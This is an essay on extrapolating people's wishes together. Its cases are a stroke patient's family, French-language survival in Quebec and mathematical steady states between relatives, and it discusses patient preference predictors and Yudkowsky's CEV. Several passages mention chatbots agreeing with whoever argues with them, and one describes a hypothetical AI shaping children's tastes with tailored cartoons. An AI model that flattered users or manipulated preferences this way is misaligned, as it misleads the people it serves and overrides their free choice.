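A second case comes closer to testing a family's authority over a patient who can speak for herself. In 2017, Ma Rongrong, in labour at a hospital in northern China, begged for a caesarean for hours before jumping to her death from a window. The Taipei Times (2017) reported that her family and her doctors blamed each other for refusing the operation, so it isn't clear who overruled her. But nobody needed to extrapolate her wishes, because she had stated them repeatedly.

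Chinese law now requires doctors to explain the risks of surgery and the alternatives to the patient and obtain her explicit consent, under Article 1219 of the Civil Code, in the *Book of Tort Liability of Civil Code of China* (National People's Congress, 2020). They turn to close relatives only when explaining this to her is impossible or inappropriate. The word "inappropriate" is broad, since a doctor may think that a diagnosis of cancer would distress the patient too much. Practice can also differ from the law. *Obligation Informed Consent and Health Care Reforms in China* describes physicians who let the family decide and then have the patient sign the form.

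In an emergency, Article 1220 lets the head of the hospital or an authorised deputy approve immediate treatment if doctors can't obtain the opinion of the patient or her close relatives. China's Supreme People's Court has explained that this includes cases where the relatives can't be identified or reached in time, won't give an opinion, or can't agree with one another. A plain refusal to consent, like Xiao's, isn't on that list. So if Li were admitted today and could still speak, her own consent should be enough, but if she were unconscious and Xiao counted as a close relative, the hospital might still hesitate.

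### A model trained on the patient's own writing

If relatives often guess a patient's wishes wrong, a computer might do better. In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey large numbers of people about their circumstances, values and treatment preferences, and a statistical model would use the answers to estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would want. Critics objected that a prediction based on other people's answers doesn't respect the patient's own reasons. Olive never appointed other women to speak for her, even if a thousand of them share her age, sex and job and would refuse the tube.

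Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tried to meet this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* with a version they call the P4. It would be a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, further trained on material from the individual patient, such as her messages and past treatment decisions. If Olive had complained for years about being fussed over, the model might detect that, along with the exceptions she made for her grandchildren.

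The P4 is still a proposal. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, in which the P4's inventors answer their critics, compares it to a "digital psychological twin" of the patient and argues that the objections don't rule out developing it. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* states its objection in its title, and Olive's case suggests how the dilemma might arise. If Olive had written clearly about feeding tubes, Joan could read what she wrote. If she had written only about buses and her grandchildren, Joan would have some reason to doubt a confident prediction about feeding tubes. Between these cases are patients who left many indirect clues. A P4 might help with them, since relatives are unlikely to read twenty years of messages.

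Existing tests of medical chatbots don't settle whether it would. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes an experiment in which four language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, recommended treatment for imagined patients. The researchers added a statement of the patient's values to each case, such as that she valued quality of life over length of life, and compared the recommendations with those for a patient who had stated no preferences. This tests whether a model responds to a stated value, but a P4 would have to infer the value. The experiment varied six kinds of value, including attitudes to risk, cost and the burden of treatment, but had no separate category for what the patient wanted for her relatives.

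Olive's messages to Joan would give a P4 some information about their relationship. They would show when Olive gave way and when she refused, and a good model might learn that she usually gave way about money and never about doctors. But the messages contain only Olive's side of the relationship and end at her stroke, so they don't include what Joan would say to her about the tube. Hearing that might have changed Olive's mind, so a model of Olive alone could predict her opinion before the conversation and miss the one she would have had afterwards.

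Joan could have the conversation with the model instead, telling it that Peter is on his way and seeing whether its answer changes. This would be a kind of joint extrapolation, because Joan might change her mind too. But chatbots tend to agree with the people using them, as Cheng and colleagues found with quarrels. If the model agreed with whoever was arguing with it, that would look very much like a mother changing her mind. Peter might talk to it the next day and get the opposite answer, and Olive couldn't tell them which conversation had gone wrong.

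Researchers could test this with patients who can still speak by asking each one about a treatment, letting her discuss it with her family for an hour, and asking her again. If a P4 could predict her second answer as well as her first, it would have captured something about how the family thinks together. The usual design would mark a prediction of the second answer wrong whenever it differed from the first, because only the first counts as correct. The test would still not settle the moral question of which answer should count, since some patients would want the second to count and others would think their family had worn them down.

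Relatives also have reasons to be wary. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how it was used. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had gone by the patient's best interests rather than what she would have chosen. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, a Bioethics Today essay, asks whether relatives' agonising over the question together might matter morally even if it doesn't make them accurate. If it does, a machine that gave Joan and Peter the answer at once would deprive them of something that matters morally, though they might be grateful to be spared the distress.

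Joan might not know what to do even with a perfect P4. Suppose it correctly predicts that Olive would say, "Do whatever you two can live with." That wish is Olive's own, and her past messages might be enough to establish both the wish and its limits, such as that she wouldn't want to be in pain or to have Joan give up her job. This is dependence of content, since Olive could have held the rule for years without knowing what her children would be able to live with. But if Joan replies that she can live with whatever her mother would have wanted, each answer depends on the other, and the doctors still don't know which treatment to give.

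Somebody in the family has to talk about themselves. Joan might admit that she wants Peter to see their mother before she dies, and that she couldn't bear to watch their mother lie in a nursing home for years. Peter might say that he would never forgive himself if they didn't at least try. The doctors could then put in the tube for a month and agree with both of them on what would count as a recovery. Olive hadn't chosen a month-long trial, and no study of her alone would have found that answer, but it would be what she asked for.

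## A community: the survival of French in Quebec

Many French-speaking Quebecers want their language to survive. The people this wish involves can't all sit down together and talk, as Olive's children could, because there are millions of them and some won't be born for a century. Thérèse, a retired bus driver in Chicoutimi, will be able to speak French for the rest of her life whatever happens to the language. But she also wants her great-grandchildren to speak it, swear in it, and think of it as theirs. She would like to be one of the people who handed French on, and whether she is will depend on people she will never meet.

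Her government shares the wish. Paul St-Pierre Plamondon's Parti Québécois won a minority in the October 2026 election. That December, he promised to "ensure the continued existence of a French-speaking people", according to Global News' *Quebec premier promises in speech to cut immigration, defend province against Ottawa*. His party wants Quebec to leave Canada, but many Quebecers who would rather stay also want to protect French.

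### Who may go to school in English

In the early 1970s, many immigrants to Quebec sent their children to English schools, and French-speaking families were having fewer children. French speakers feared that newcomers would join the English-speaking minority. In 1977 the legislature passed the Charter of the French Language, often called Bill 101, to make French the normal language of government, work and business. Its preamble, in BLG's annotated *Charter of the French Language*, calls French "the instrument by which that people has articulated its identity".

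The Charter required children to attend school in French through secondary school. The main exception was for children with a parent who had gone to elementary school in English in Quebec. Canada's 1982 constitution gave citizens who had gone to school in English anywhere in the country the right to have their children schooled in English, and the courts and the legislature later widened the exception to match.

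Today the rule covers public schools and subsidised private ones. According to the Western Québec School Board, a child can generally attend an English school if she or a sibling has done most of their schooling in English in Canada, or if a parent who is a Canadian citizen did most of their elementary schooling in English in Canada. Some families without these rights paid to send their children briefly to unsubsidised English schools in order to gain them. A 2010 act made it an offence to run a school for that purpose (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2010).

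After secondary school, students can apply to study in either language, though a 2022 revision of the Charter limited the number of places at English-language colleges, which students usually enter at 17. Head Topics' *Quebec Plans 2027 Bill to Reform French Language Charter* reports that the government plans a bill in 2027 to reserve English-language colleges for people already eligible for English schooling. The previous government had tried to extend the school rules to vocational training and adult education. Its minister said this would move 27,000 students to French institutions, as CTV News reported in *Quebec introduces bill to expand scope of Bill 101*, but he introduced the bill only days before the legislative session ended.

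The latest official figures come from a survey of 44,634 people aged 15 and over in 2024 and 2025. In the Institut de la statistique du Québec's *Langue parlée le plus souvent à la maison*, 71 per cent speak mostly French at home, 9 per cent mostly English and 7 per cent mostly some other language. The rest use two or more languages equally. On the island of Montreal, only 42 per cent speak mostly French at home. The Office québécois de la langue française (2022) compared censuses and found that the share of Quebecers speaking mostly French at home fell between 2016 and 2021. The questions in the 2024–2025 survey were worded differently, so its figures can't show whether that decline has continued.

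The age groups differ mainly in how much English they use. According to the Institut de la statistique du Québec's *Les principaux traits linguistiques de la population québécoise en 2025* (2026), about 92 per cent of people in every age group speak French with family or friends. But 51 per cent of those under 35 also speak English with them, compared with 25 per cent of those aged 55 and over. Young people seem to be adding English to their private lives more than they are giving up French, though some may use less English as they get older.

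### A good that nobody can have alone

The Montreal philosopher Charles Taylor has made two arguments that bear on Thérèse's wish. In his essay "Irreducibly Social Goods", he argues that what is good for a society is not always the sum of what is good for its members. The value of a dam is such a sum. The dam can't protect one house in the valley without protecting the neighbours' houses too, but its value still lies in what it does for each household, and a family with its own flood wall wouldn't need it.

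French is different because nobody could privately supply Thérèse with everything she enjoys in it. Quebec's strongest swear words come from the church, and she enjoys them because everyone around her knows what a tabernacle is and why her grandmother would have been shocked. Taylor holds that some goods exist only against a background of shared meanings, and that others consist partly in people's common understanding that they matter. We can't divide either kind into a portion for each person.

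Someone might object that only individuals laugh at a joke. If Quebecers drifted into English over sixty years and nobody minded, it is hard to say who would have lost anything. Taylor could answer that a valuable way of living would have gone, but that won't persuade anyone who thinks a loss must be a loss for somebody. The objection doesn't affect his more modest claim that nobody can describe what French gives Thérèse without describing what other people do with it. An extrapolator therefore has to include those people in its model of her.

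### Making future French speakers

Taylor makes his other argument in *The Politics of Recognition*, which also claims that our identity is partly shaped by how others recognise us. He points out that policies of survival, such as Quebec's laws, try to create members of the community by ensuring that future generations will see themselves as French speakers. This goes further than making French available to people who already want it. Taylor thinks a liberal society may pursue such a goal if it protects basic rights and respects people who don't share the goal. He doesn't count choosing the language of a state school among those rights.

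The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas replied in an essay that appears with Taylor's in *Multiculturalism* (Gutmann, Taylor and colleagues, 1994). He argues that we can't preserve a culture the way we preserve a species. Conservationists can save a crane by protecting its marsh and hatching its eggs, but a culture lasts only if the people who grow up in it become convinced that it is worth continuing. The state can make this possible, but guaranteeing it would take away the freedom to say yes or no that people need to make the tradition their own.

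The school rule falls short of a guarantee. Every school has to teach in some language, and a girl who arrives from Manila at four can't choose French at twenty if she never learned it. She will probably learn English anyway, living in North America. The Institut de la statistique du Québec found that among Quebecers born in Canada to at least one immigrant parent, 83 per cent speak French with family or friends and 74 per cent speak English. Only 43 per cent use a third language, compared with 71 per cent of people born abroad, although the two groups' families may come from different countries. The girl's grandmother may want descendants who speak Tagalog as much as Thérèse wants descendants who speak French, but Tagalog has no equivalent of the Charter to protect it.

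Habermas's objection is stronger against restricting colleges, whose students are adults or nearly so. Québec solidaire and the Conservatives, two of the opposition parties, say that adults should choose for themselves. Supporters of the restriction answer that the language people study in affects which language they use in daily life. The ministère de la Langue française's *Principaux constats* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of people who finished their education in French write private messages mostly in French, compared with 12 per cent of those who finished in English. Much of this gap must come from people choosing to study in the language they already preferred. The gap is also large among people who speak mostly a third language at home (50 per cent compared with 4 per cent), but they too may have chosen a college to suit the life they wanted.

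Quebec's French-language commissioner, Benoît Dubreuil, supports extending the rule to colleges. But he also wants primary and secondary schools to do more to win pupils over to a common culture, as Le Lac-St-Jean reported in *Le commissaire à la langue française en faveur de la loi 101*. This is partly a concession to Habermas's point, since a student can study in French for two years of college and leave with no affection for the language.

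K. Anthony Appiah, another philosopher in the same volume, worries about the power one generation has over the next. If parents want their daughter to accept an arranged marriage and she refuses, liberals side with the daughter. Appiah doesn't see why a generation should have more authority over its successors than those parents have over her. This is a good argument against forcing adults to live in French, but a weaker one against teaching it to six-year-olds, because a child who learns French can still learn English and later use whichever she likes.

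### Extrapolating the speakers one by one

Suppose an AI extrapolates Thérèse alone. It tells her how other small languages have fared and how the school rules burden the families who dislike them, and it gives her time to think. She might stop caring whether her descendants use the officially approved word for email. She would probably still want them to speak French and to want to speak it, so she would be disappointed if they spoke it only to comply with the law.

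The extrapolator therefore ends up with a wish about other people's wishes. Extrapolating every French speaker in Quebec could turn up millions who agree with Thérèse, but it still wouldn't show what the great-grandchildren want. Cederborg's veto, under which the AI would act on a wish about someone only with that person's approval, doesn't help. The great-grandchildren don't exist yet, and once they do, their schooling will have influenced whether they approve of it.

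Separate extrapolation has trouble even with people who are already alive. Thérèse's grandson Mathieu and his wife are one of twenty young couples on a Montreal street. Each couple wants to raise its children in French, but only if at least ten of the others do, because otherwise the children will answer in English anyway. If all twenty start in French, none has a reason to stop, but if only five start, all five will give up. An extrapolator that considers only Mathieu and his wife has to assume what the other nineteen couples will do, and that assumption will determine the answer.

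It could instead ask each couple which of the two streets they would rather live on. If nearly all of them choose the French one, their individual wishes are enough to decide the question, and the couples only need to know that they agree. But after twenty years on the English street, the same couples might well prefer that one, much as each Ruth preferred the life she had led.

### Who counts as the community

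Extrapolating the community as a whole first requires deciding who belongs to it. KPU's *The Canadian School of Thought* quotes Will Kymlicka, another Canadian philosopher, who defines a culture as "an intergenerational community" with its own language, history and territory. By that definition, the community also includes people who are not alive now.

In a hypothetical example, a small town is building one new school, which could teach only in French or let parents choose between French and English classes. The AI extrapolates everyone who might have a claim to be consulted and adds them one group at a time. The numbers are invented.

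| Who is included | Want French only | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| French speakers | 40 | 60 | 67% |
| + 20 English speakers | 43 | 80 | 54% |
| + 20 immigrants | 51 | 100 | 51% |
| + 20 people who have left | 56 | 120 | 47% |
| + 40 future pupils, if the school is French only | 86 | 160 | 54% |
| + 40 future pupils, if parents choose | 66 | 160 | 41% |

Nobody changes their mind in the first four rows, but the majority for a French-only school disappears when the AI counts the people who have left. Most of them moved to Toronto and like English well enough, though people who left another town might be homesick and keener on French than anyone.

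Counting the future pupils doesn't break the tie. On the table's assumptions, 30 of the 40 would favour a French-only school if they had attended one, but only 10 would if their parents had been able to choose. So the enlarged community would approve of the town's decision whether it built the French-only school or offered a choice.

Even the first row is hard to fill in, because the answer depends on who counts as a French speaker. In the official survey, 71 per cent of Quebecers speak mostly French at home, 82 per cent have French among the languages they use most at home, and 92 per cent speak it with family or friends. A girl who speaks Arabic to her mother and French to her best friend belongs to the community on the broadest definition but not on the narrowest.

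Canadian law draws a boundary of this kind. Under section 23 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, citizens whose first language is that of their province's English or French minority can have their children taught in it. That clause takes effect in Quebec only through a Crown proclamation authorised by Quebec's legislature or government, and according to the legal library CAIJ, none has been made. A Canadian citizen who grew up speaking English in Nairobi and went to school there therefore gains no right to an English school for her children in Quebec, although she would if the clause applied. French speakers who worry about their numbers have a reason to oppose bringing it into force, which she has a reason to want. If the AI let the present members decide who belongs, it would first have to know whether she was one of them.

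First Nations make it even harder to decide who belongs to the community. Their languages were spoken in Quebec before French, and only about 0.2 per cent of Quebecers now speak an Indigenous language with family or friends. The Eastern Door reported in *Bills nixed at National Assembly* that the Mohawk Council of Kahnawake opposed the bill on adult and vocational education because it expected the bill to harm its members. French speakers will outnumber Mohawks on every question about language if the extrapolator counts Mohawks as Quebecers, but leaving them out would ignore people who have to live with the result.

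CEV includes everyone alive, so it doesn't have to draw any such line. But most of the world's eight billion people have no view about schools in Quebec, and Yudkowsky's measure gives weak preferences little weight. The AI would probably leave the matter to Quebecers, and would then have to determine who counts as a Quebecer.

### Whether each person's wish is enough

An individualist may think the problem is easier than it looks, because Thérèse's wish for a French-speaking society is still her wish. An AI can extrapolate her and find that wish, then do the same for everyone else and weigh the results, without having to ask what "the community" wants.

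Taylor's first argument doesn't refute this. One person can want a good that nobody can have alone, just as one person can want to dance a tango. If a minister announces that the Quebec nation wants French to survive, extrapolating individuals would show how many people in Quebec want that and how strongly. It would count a francophone who finds the subject tedious, while extrapolating the community as a single mind might leave him out.

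But the AI also has to know what would fulfil Thérèse's wish. Suppose it made cartoons so well matched to each child's tastes that every child in Quebec grew up adoring French. Thérèse's descendants would then speak French and want to speak it. If she learned how this had happened, she would probably feel that the AI had cheated. She had hoped that they would be free to drop French and would find it worth keeping, as she did. Habermas says a living culture needs something close to this, and here it is part of Thérèse's own volition. An extrapolator could find the wish by studying her alone, but only her descendants can fulfil it, by freely choosing to keep French.

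Studying Thérèse alone would also miss how the wish may change. Nadia, who grew up speaking French and Arabic in Algiers, moves in next door. At first Thérèse thinks Nadia's French is a bit formal. Ten years later she uses some of Nadia's expressions, Nadia swears like a Quebecer, and both would be sorry if their grandchildren spoke only the French that Thérèse learned as a girl. Thérèse's earlier wish for a French-speaking Quebec didn't specify this kind of French.

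The individualist can answer that a good extrapolation of Thérèse would include Nadia. But Thérèse and Nadia change each other, as Bob and Amanda would, so the AI would have to extrapolate the two women together, even though the wishes it reported would still be those of individuals.

An AI that can't settle what future Quebecers will want could still help keep French available to them. It is easier for a later generation to give up French than to recover it after a generation has grown up without it. This favours paying for good French schools, books and television, and gives some support to requiring French in elementary school. It gives much less support to turning a nineteen-year-old away from an English college, because she already speaks French and can decide for herself what to do with it.

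## What extrapolating people together would require

Thérèse and Nadia changed each other's idea of good French, so an AI can't finish working out what either woman would want until it knows what the other would want. It would face the same problem with close friends, with spouses, and with Marek and his daughter. If x stands for one person's ideal and y for the other's, then

x = f(y) and y = g(x)

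where f describes how the first person's ideal responds to the second's, and g describes the reverse. Separate extrapolation picks some value for y, such as what the second person is like today, and works out x from it. Joint extrapolation looks for a pair of ideals that fit together, so that x is what the first person would want given y, and y is what the second would want given x. Such a pair is a steady state, because neither person would change further given what the other has become.

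Most ideals aren't numbers, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with one that is.

### Two sisters

Moira and Jean are sisters in their sixties who have barely spoken since they sold their mother's house. At present, neither gives the other any of her time. Suppose that Moira, as the sister she wishes she were, would give the relationship two days a month whatever Jean did, plus half a day for every day that Jean gave. Jean's ideal works in the same way. If x is Moira's number of days and y is Jean's, then

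x = 2 + 0.5y and y = 2 + 0.5x

If the AI leaves Jean at today's 0 days, Moira would want to give 2. If it first idealises Jean separately, with Moira still at 0, Jean would want to give 2 days, and Moira would respond by wanting to give 3. But if Jean saw Moira giving 3 days, she would want to give 3.5, and Moira would then want to give 3.75. The numbers stop changing when both sisters reach 4 days, since 4 = 2 + 0.5 × 4.

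Moira's rule is the same in all three calculations. The answer of 2 days is what she would want if her sister never forgave her, but her sister might forgive her.

For any two rules of this kind, x = a + by and y = c + dx, where b is the influence of Jean's days on Moira's ideal and d is the influence of Moira's days on Jean's. Putting the second equation into the first gives

x = (a + bc) / (1 − bd) and y = (c + ad) / (1 − bd)

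For the sisters, that is 3 / 0.75, or 4 days each. When both influences are positive, the solution makes sense only if their product, bd, is less than 1. If Moira gives an extra day, Jean gives half a day more, and Moira then adds a quarter of a day. Moira's next addition is a sixteenth of a day, and the additions soon become negligible. One sister can even add more than a day for each extra day the other gives, as long as the product stays below 1. If Moira's influence on Jean were 1.2 and Jean's on Moira 0.5, they would settle at 7.5 days for Moira and 11 for Jean.

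If both influences are 1.2, each sister wants to give 1.2 more days for every day the other gives. Updating them together gives 2 days, then 4.4, then 7.3, and by the eighth round each wants to give more than 30 days a month. The formula gives −10 days each, which satisfies both equations, but nobody can give a negative number of days. If we capped the answer at 30, the sisters would settle there, but only because of the cap. Real sisters have other things to do, so they would presumably respond less as the days added up, and the extrapolator would need to know how quickly their responses shrank.

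The table shows Moira's answer for different influences, assuming that each sister influences the other equally.

| Influence | Jean left at 0 days | Jean idealised separately | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 3.8 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 4.4 | no sensible answer |

When the influences are weak, idealising Jean separately gives almost the right answer, so joint extrapolation is hardly worth the trouble. Joint extrapolation matters a great deal when the influences are strong, but then small errors in estimating them can change the result substantially. An influence of 0.8 would give 10 days instead of 20, so an AI that misjudged the influence by 0.1 would be wrong by a factor of two.

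### Romeo, Juliet and the spaghetti

Economists have used the same kind of equation to describe people who care about each other's happiness. *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* describes Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other. Both have "abdominal hedonimeters", presumably so that each can read how happy the other is. If Romeo eats a plate of spaghetti, Juliet is pleased for him, which pleases Romeo, which pleases Juliet again. Suppose the plate itself gives him one unit of happiness, and each gains half a unit for every unit the other has. The product of the two influences is again 0.25, so Romeo ends up with 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33 units, and Juliet with half that, about 0.67.

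In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, the economist Theodore Bergstrom (1999) developed a general theory of systems in which each person's utility, a measure of how well things are going for them, depends on what they consume and on other people's utilities. He asked when such a system gives each person a single definite ranking of the ways to share things out. He showed how to study the well-behaved systems using matrices with a dominant diagonal, which roughly means that each person's own entry outweighs the combined entries for everyone else. For two people, after adjusting for differences in units, the condition is that the product of their influences on each other is less than 1.

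Bergstrom's mathematics applies to Moira and Jean, but he uses it to study happiness. Romeo's liking for spaghetti and his concern for Juliet stay the same while the couple's happiness goes up and down. That resembles dependence of content, where the rules stay fixed, more than dependence of formation, where they can change. For example, after a few years of visits, Moira might stop counting Jean's days altogether, and the equation x = 2 + 0.5y would no longer describe her.

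### When there are two steady states

The daughter who rings her mother every Sunday would talk about her own troubles if her mother did the same, but not otherwise. Her mother, who may be hiding an illness, would likewise open up only if her daughter did. There are therefore two steady states, since neither has a reason to change when both are open or when both are guarded.

Suppose the daughter is open today and her mother is guarded. If the AI updates the daughter first, she sees a guarded mother and becomes guarded too, and both stay guarded. If it updates the mother first, she sees an open daughter and tells her about the illness, and both stay open. If it updates both at once, the daughter becomes guarded and the mother becomes open, then they switch back, and they never settle. The women are the same in every run, so whether the daughter hears about the illness depends on the order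 in which the AI updates them.

Yudkowsky would let an AI try a second order of evaluation if the first gave no coherent answer, though he means the order of the steps in an extrapolation rather than the order in which people change. If the second order failed too, the AI should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense. He wants the AI to try very few alternatives, and he wants someone to check the result, so that the programmers can't keep searching until they find an answer they like. This precaution is sensible but wouldn't help the daughter, because both orders give coherent answers and the AI would stop at the first one it tried. His remark about "figuring it both ways and computing the spread" is more useful here, because an AI that ran both orders would at least discover that the result depended on its own method.

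It could then describe both outcomes to the two women and ask which they would prefer. They would probably both choose openness, so the order of updating wouldn't matter. But if they had spent years being guarded, they might have come to value their privacy, and each outcome would have its own supporters, as Ruth's two lives did.

The AI could also check whether it has idealised their rules enough. The daughter wishes she were better, and after more thought she might decide that a good daughter should be open first and stay open. Her mother would then open up as well, and only one steady state would remain. So one person adopting a more generous rule can be enough. Shun had such a rule, serving his father no matter how his father treated him.

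### When one wants to match and the other to differ

Tomek wants to play whatever instrument his cousin Lena plays, but Lena wants to play something he doesn't. The family owns a piano and a violin. If both play the piano, Lena will switch to the violin and Tomek will follow her. She will then go back to the piano, and so will he. No choice of instruments satisfies them both, because one of them always wants to switch.

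They might do better if they could divide their time. Suppose Tomek would want to spend a share x of his practice on the piano, and Lena a share y of hers. His rule is x = y and hers is y = 1 − x, so there is a steady state in which both spend half their time on each instrument. If both start on the piano and take turns to update, they repeat the same cycle as before. But if both move only halfway towards what they want in each round, they gradually approach the steady state. So the size of the steps can matter as well as the order.

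Lena probably doesn't want this steady state. It satisfies her equation, but she wanted to be different from her cousin, and now they practise exactly the same things for the same amount of time. An extrapolator that accepted any steady state it found would miss this.

### What the theorems guarantee

A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer explains why dividing their time gave the cousins a steady state. Roughly, at least one steady state exists if the possible ideals form a continuous range with definite limits and a small change in one person's ideal never makes the other's jump. The cousins didn't meet these conditions when each had to choose a single instrument, but they did once they could play both.

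There may still be several steady states, and the theorem gives no way to choose between them. Suppose the mother's and daughter's openness can be anything from 0 to 1, and that each would respond to the other's openness, y, with openness of 3y² − 2y³. Each mostly ignores small signs of openness but responds strongly around the middle of the scale. There are steady states with both women at 0, both at 0.5 and both at 1. If they both start at 0.6, they move to 0.65, then 0.72, and approach 1. If they both start at 0.4, they move to 0.35, then 0.28, and approach 0. A small difference in how open they both are today can therefore lead to opposite results.

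A stronger condition, called contraction, guarantees that there is exactly one steady state and that the process reaches it from any starting point. A process is a contraction if every round brings any two starting points closer together by at least some fixed proportion. The sisters' rules meet this condition because each round halves the distance between any two starting points. The mother's and daughter's rules don't, because starting points of 0.4 and 0.6, which are 0.2 apart, end up about 0.3 apart after one round.

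Nothing guarantees that people's ideals meet the contraction condition. The psychologists who studied couples found that a partner's encouragement had only modest effects over six months, which is mildly reassuring. But they measured progress towards ideals people already had, and an extrapolation might cover fifty years. Contraction is also most likely to fail when people influence each other strongly, which is when joint extrapolation matters most.

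### Starting from the people as they are

When Yudkowsky writes that evaluation "can iterate into a steady state", he is discussing how an AI could find out what one person means by wisdom. The AI would already need a definition of wisdom to work out what you would mean by "wise" if you were wiser, so it can start with the definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster. It can then work out what definition that wiser person would choose, and so on. He compares this to climbing a mountain from the foothills of your present self, and says the AI should keep track of how far it has come.

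The same method works for two people. The AI would work out a slightly better Moira in response to today's Jean, and a slightly better Jean in response to today's Moira, and then let each respond to the new version of the other. Starting from the present also keeps the AI from accepting an answer just because it solves the equations. An AI that only did the algebra could report that each sister wants to give −10 days. If it worked forward from today instead, it would find the numbers growing without limit, which would show that something was wrong.

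Working forward also lets the AI stop early. If Moira would readily agree to 3 days but find 4 hard to imagine, the AI might help her with 3 and wait. Yudkowsky thinks a distant extrapolation should have much less power to make something happen than to prevent it. So Moira's distant self shouldn't have the AI fill up her calendar. But if Moira were about to sell the flat near Jean's house, her distant self's regret might be a good reason for the AI to warn her.

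### Four procedures compared

An AI meant to help people with jointly defined ideals could extrapolate them separately, extrapolate them together, extrapolate only each person's rule for responding to the other, or leave the matter to them. The table shows how well each procedure handles the three kinds of dependence.

| Procedure | Fulfilment | Content | Formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate extrapolation | Yes, with a forecast of the other person | Only if the other person stays much the same | No |
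| Joint extrapolation | Yes | Yes, if the rules lead to one steady state | Only as a range of possible outcomes |
| Extrapolating each person's rule | Yes, with a forecast of the other person | Yes, once someone supplies the facts about the other person | Only limits on how the person may change |
| Leaving it to the people | Yes, if both are willing | Yes, but slowly | Yes, though it may turn out badly |

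Separate extrapolation is enough for the man who has quarrelled with his brother, because his ideal stays the same whatever his brother does. It doesn't work for the sisters, because each one's answer of 3 days would change once she saw the other giving 3.

Joint extrapolation corrects this, but the AI needs much more information. It has to know how strongly each person influences the other, and someone has to choose where to start, whom to update first and how large the steps should be. Two people can also settle on an arrangement in which one dominates the other, as in the case of the deferential wife, so a steady state isn't necessarily fair.

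Detailed simulation may also create an ethical problem, since Yudkowsky worries that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be a person. He writes that if the AI may use only simulations that aren't conscious, its predictions about individuals may be less accurate, though it might still be able to predict what humanity as a whole would want. He also worries that this restriction could bias the results. Extrapolating a couple together seems especially likely to raise the problem, because the AI would have to model years of their arguments and reconciliations. A rough statistical model might be enough to predict a vote, but probably not how Moira would take an apology.

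An AI that extrapolated only Moira's rule would report "two days, plus half of whatever Jean gives." Moira could check this rule herself, and it would stay useful if Jean changed or the AI had misjudged Jean. It also shows that Moira would want to give at least two days whatever Jean does, so she could start there. But if the AI combined both people's rules to fill in the numbers, it would be extrapolating them jointly again, and it might have to choose between steady states.

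In their first week, the violinists had no rule that determined how they would want to play five years later, so this procedure had nothing to find. But people do have views about how they may be changed. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls these "preference-change preferences", which are about how one's preferences are formed, and distinguishes them from "meta-preferences", which are about which preferences to have, such as a wish to lose a prejudice. On one account the paper discusses, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable ways to change someone's preferences, whereas learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable. A violinist might accept that his partner's playing could change his taste but object if she changed it by sulking.

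Franklin and colleagues also point out that any definition of idealised preferences depends on meta-preferences. Many philosophers and economists define them as what someone would want after calm, informed reflection, but some people feel that their true preferences show in more emotional moments. Moira may remember the house when she thinks calmly about Jean, but want to forgive her when she hears her voice. The AI therefore has to ask Moira which of these states she trusts more. Her answer wouldn't settle everything, because Franklin and colleagues think a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

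Ruth's preferences about how she changes could rule out some possible friends, such as one who lied to her, but she would probably accept the influence of either the printmaker or the campaigner. An AI could not determine from those preferences alone which life to prepare her for.

Leaving that kind of question to the people involved has a clear advantage, because the ideal they form is then their own. This fits Yudkowsky's advice to leave options open where the outcomes spread. He also says that when an extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. For Ruth, leaving options open would mean that the AI didn't arrange her life around one neighbour before she had got to know either of them.

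Yudkowsky also holds back because he thinks people should invent their own philosophies instead of asking their extrapolated volitions for them, in case they forget any other way of finding an answer. Similarly, if Mary and John asked an AI every evening what they would agree on after a longer talk, they might stop talking to each other, and the AI would have less and less information to work from.

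But some people can't be left to work things out. Olive could no longer speak, a baby can't negotiate its upbringing, and Moira and Jean aren't on speaking terms. The AI can still help the sisters without predicting where they will end up. It could tell Moira what her own rule implies, remind her of Jean's birthday and offer to arrange a meeting. In Olive's case, somebody had to make a prediction because her doctors had to decide about the feeding tube.

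### When relationships overlap

Jean has two sons, whose wives have parents and friends. If the AI must extrapolate Moira with Jean because they change each other, it seems it must extrapolate Jean with her sons for the same reason, and so on until it has linked nearly everyone alive.

Adding people can also remove a steady state that existed without them. Suppose Moira and Jean have a brother, Hugh, and each of the three would give the family 2 days a month plus half a day for every day each of the others gave. Every pair passes the earlier test, since 0.5 × 0.5 is only 0.25. But if all three give x days, then x = 2 + 0.5x + 0.5x, or x = 2 + x, which has no solution. Each round adds another 2 days for everyone, without end. If each influence were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the three would settle at 5 days each.

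In a larger group, there is a single steady state if the total influence of everyone else on each person is less than 1. This is the dominant diagonal condition again. Bergstrom extends the theory to infinitely many linked people, including successive generations.

The total also shows how far the AI has to look. Suppose it is 0.5 for everybody, and the AI is wrong by a day about everyone six or more links away from Moira. The error halves with each link, so it changes Moira's answer by at most a sixty-fourth of a day, or about 22 minutes. The AI could leave these people as they are. But if the total were 0.9, the same error could change her answer by about half a day. So no fixed number of links is right for everybody, and the AI would need to look further in a close-knit village than among people who mostly keep to themselves.

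One person's concern for another can also lead someone else to help less. Bergstrom (1970), in *A Scandinavian Consensus Solution for Efficient Income Distribution Among Nonmalevolent Consumers*, considers two people who both care about a third. Suppose Hugh is short of money and his sister Moira sends him some. Their sister Jean benefits too, because she worries about him less. Hugh's income is then like a public good for his sisters, and each may be tempted to leave the giving to the other. An AI that extrapolated Moira and Jean without Hugh would miss this temptation.

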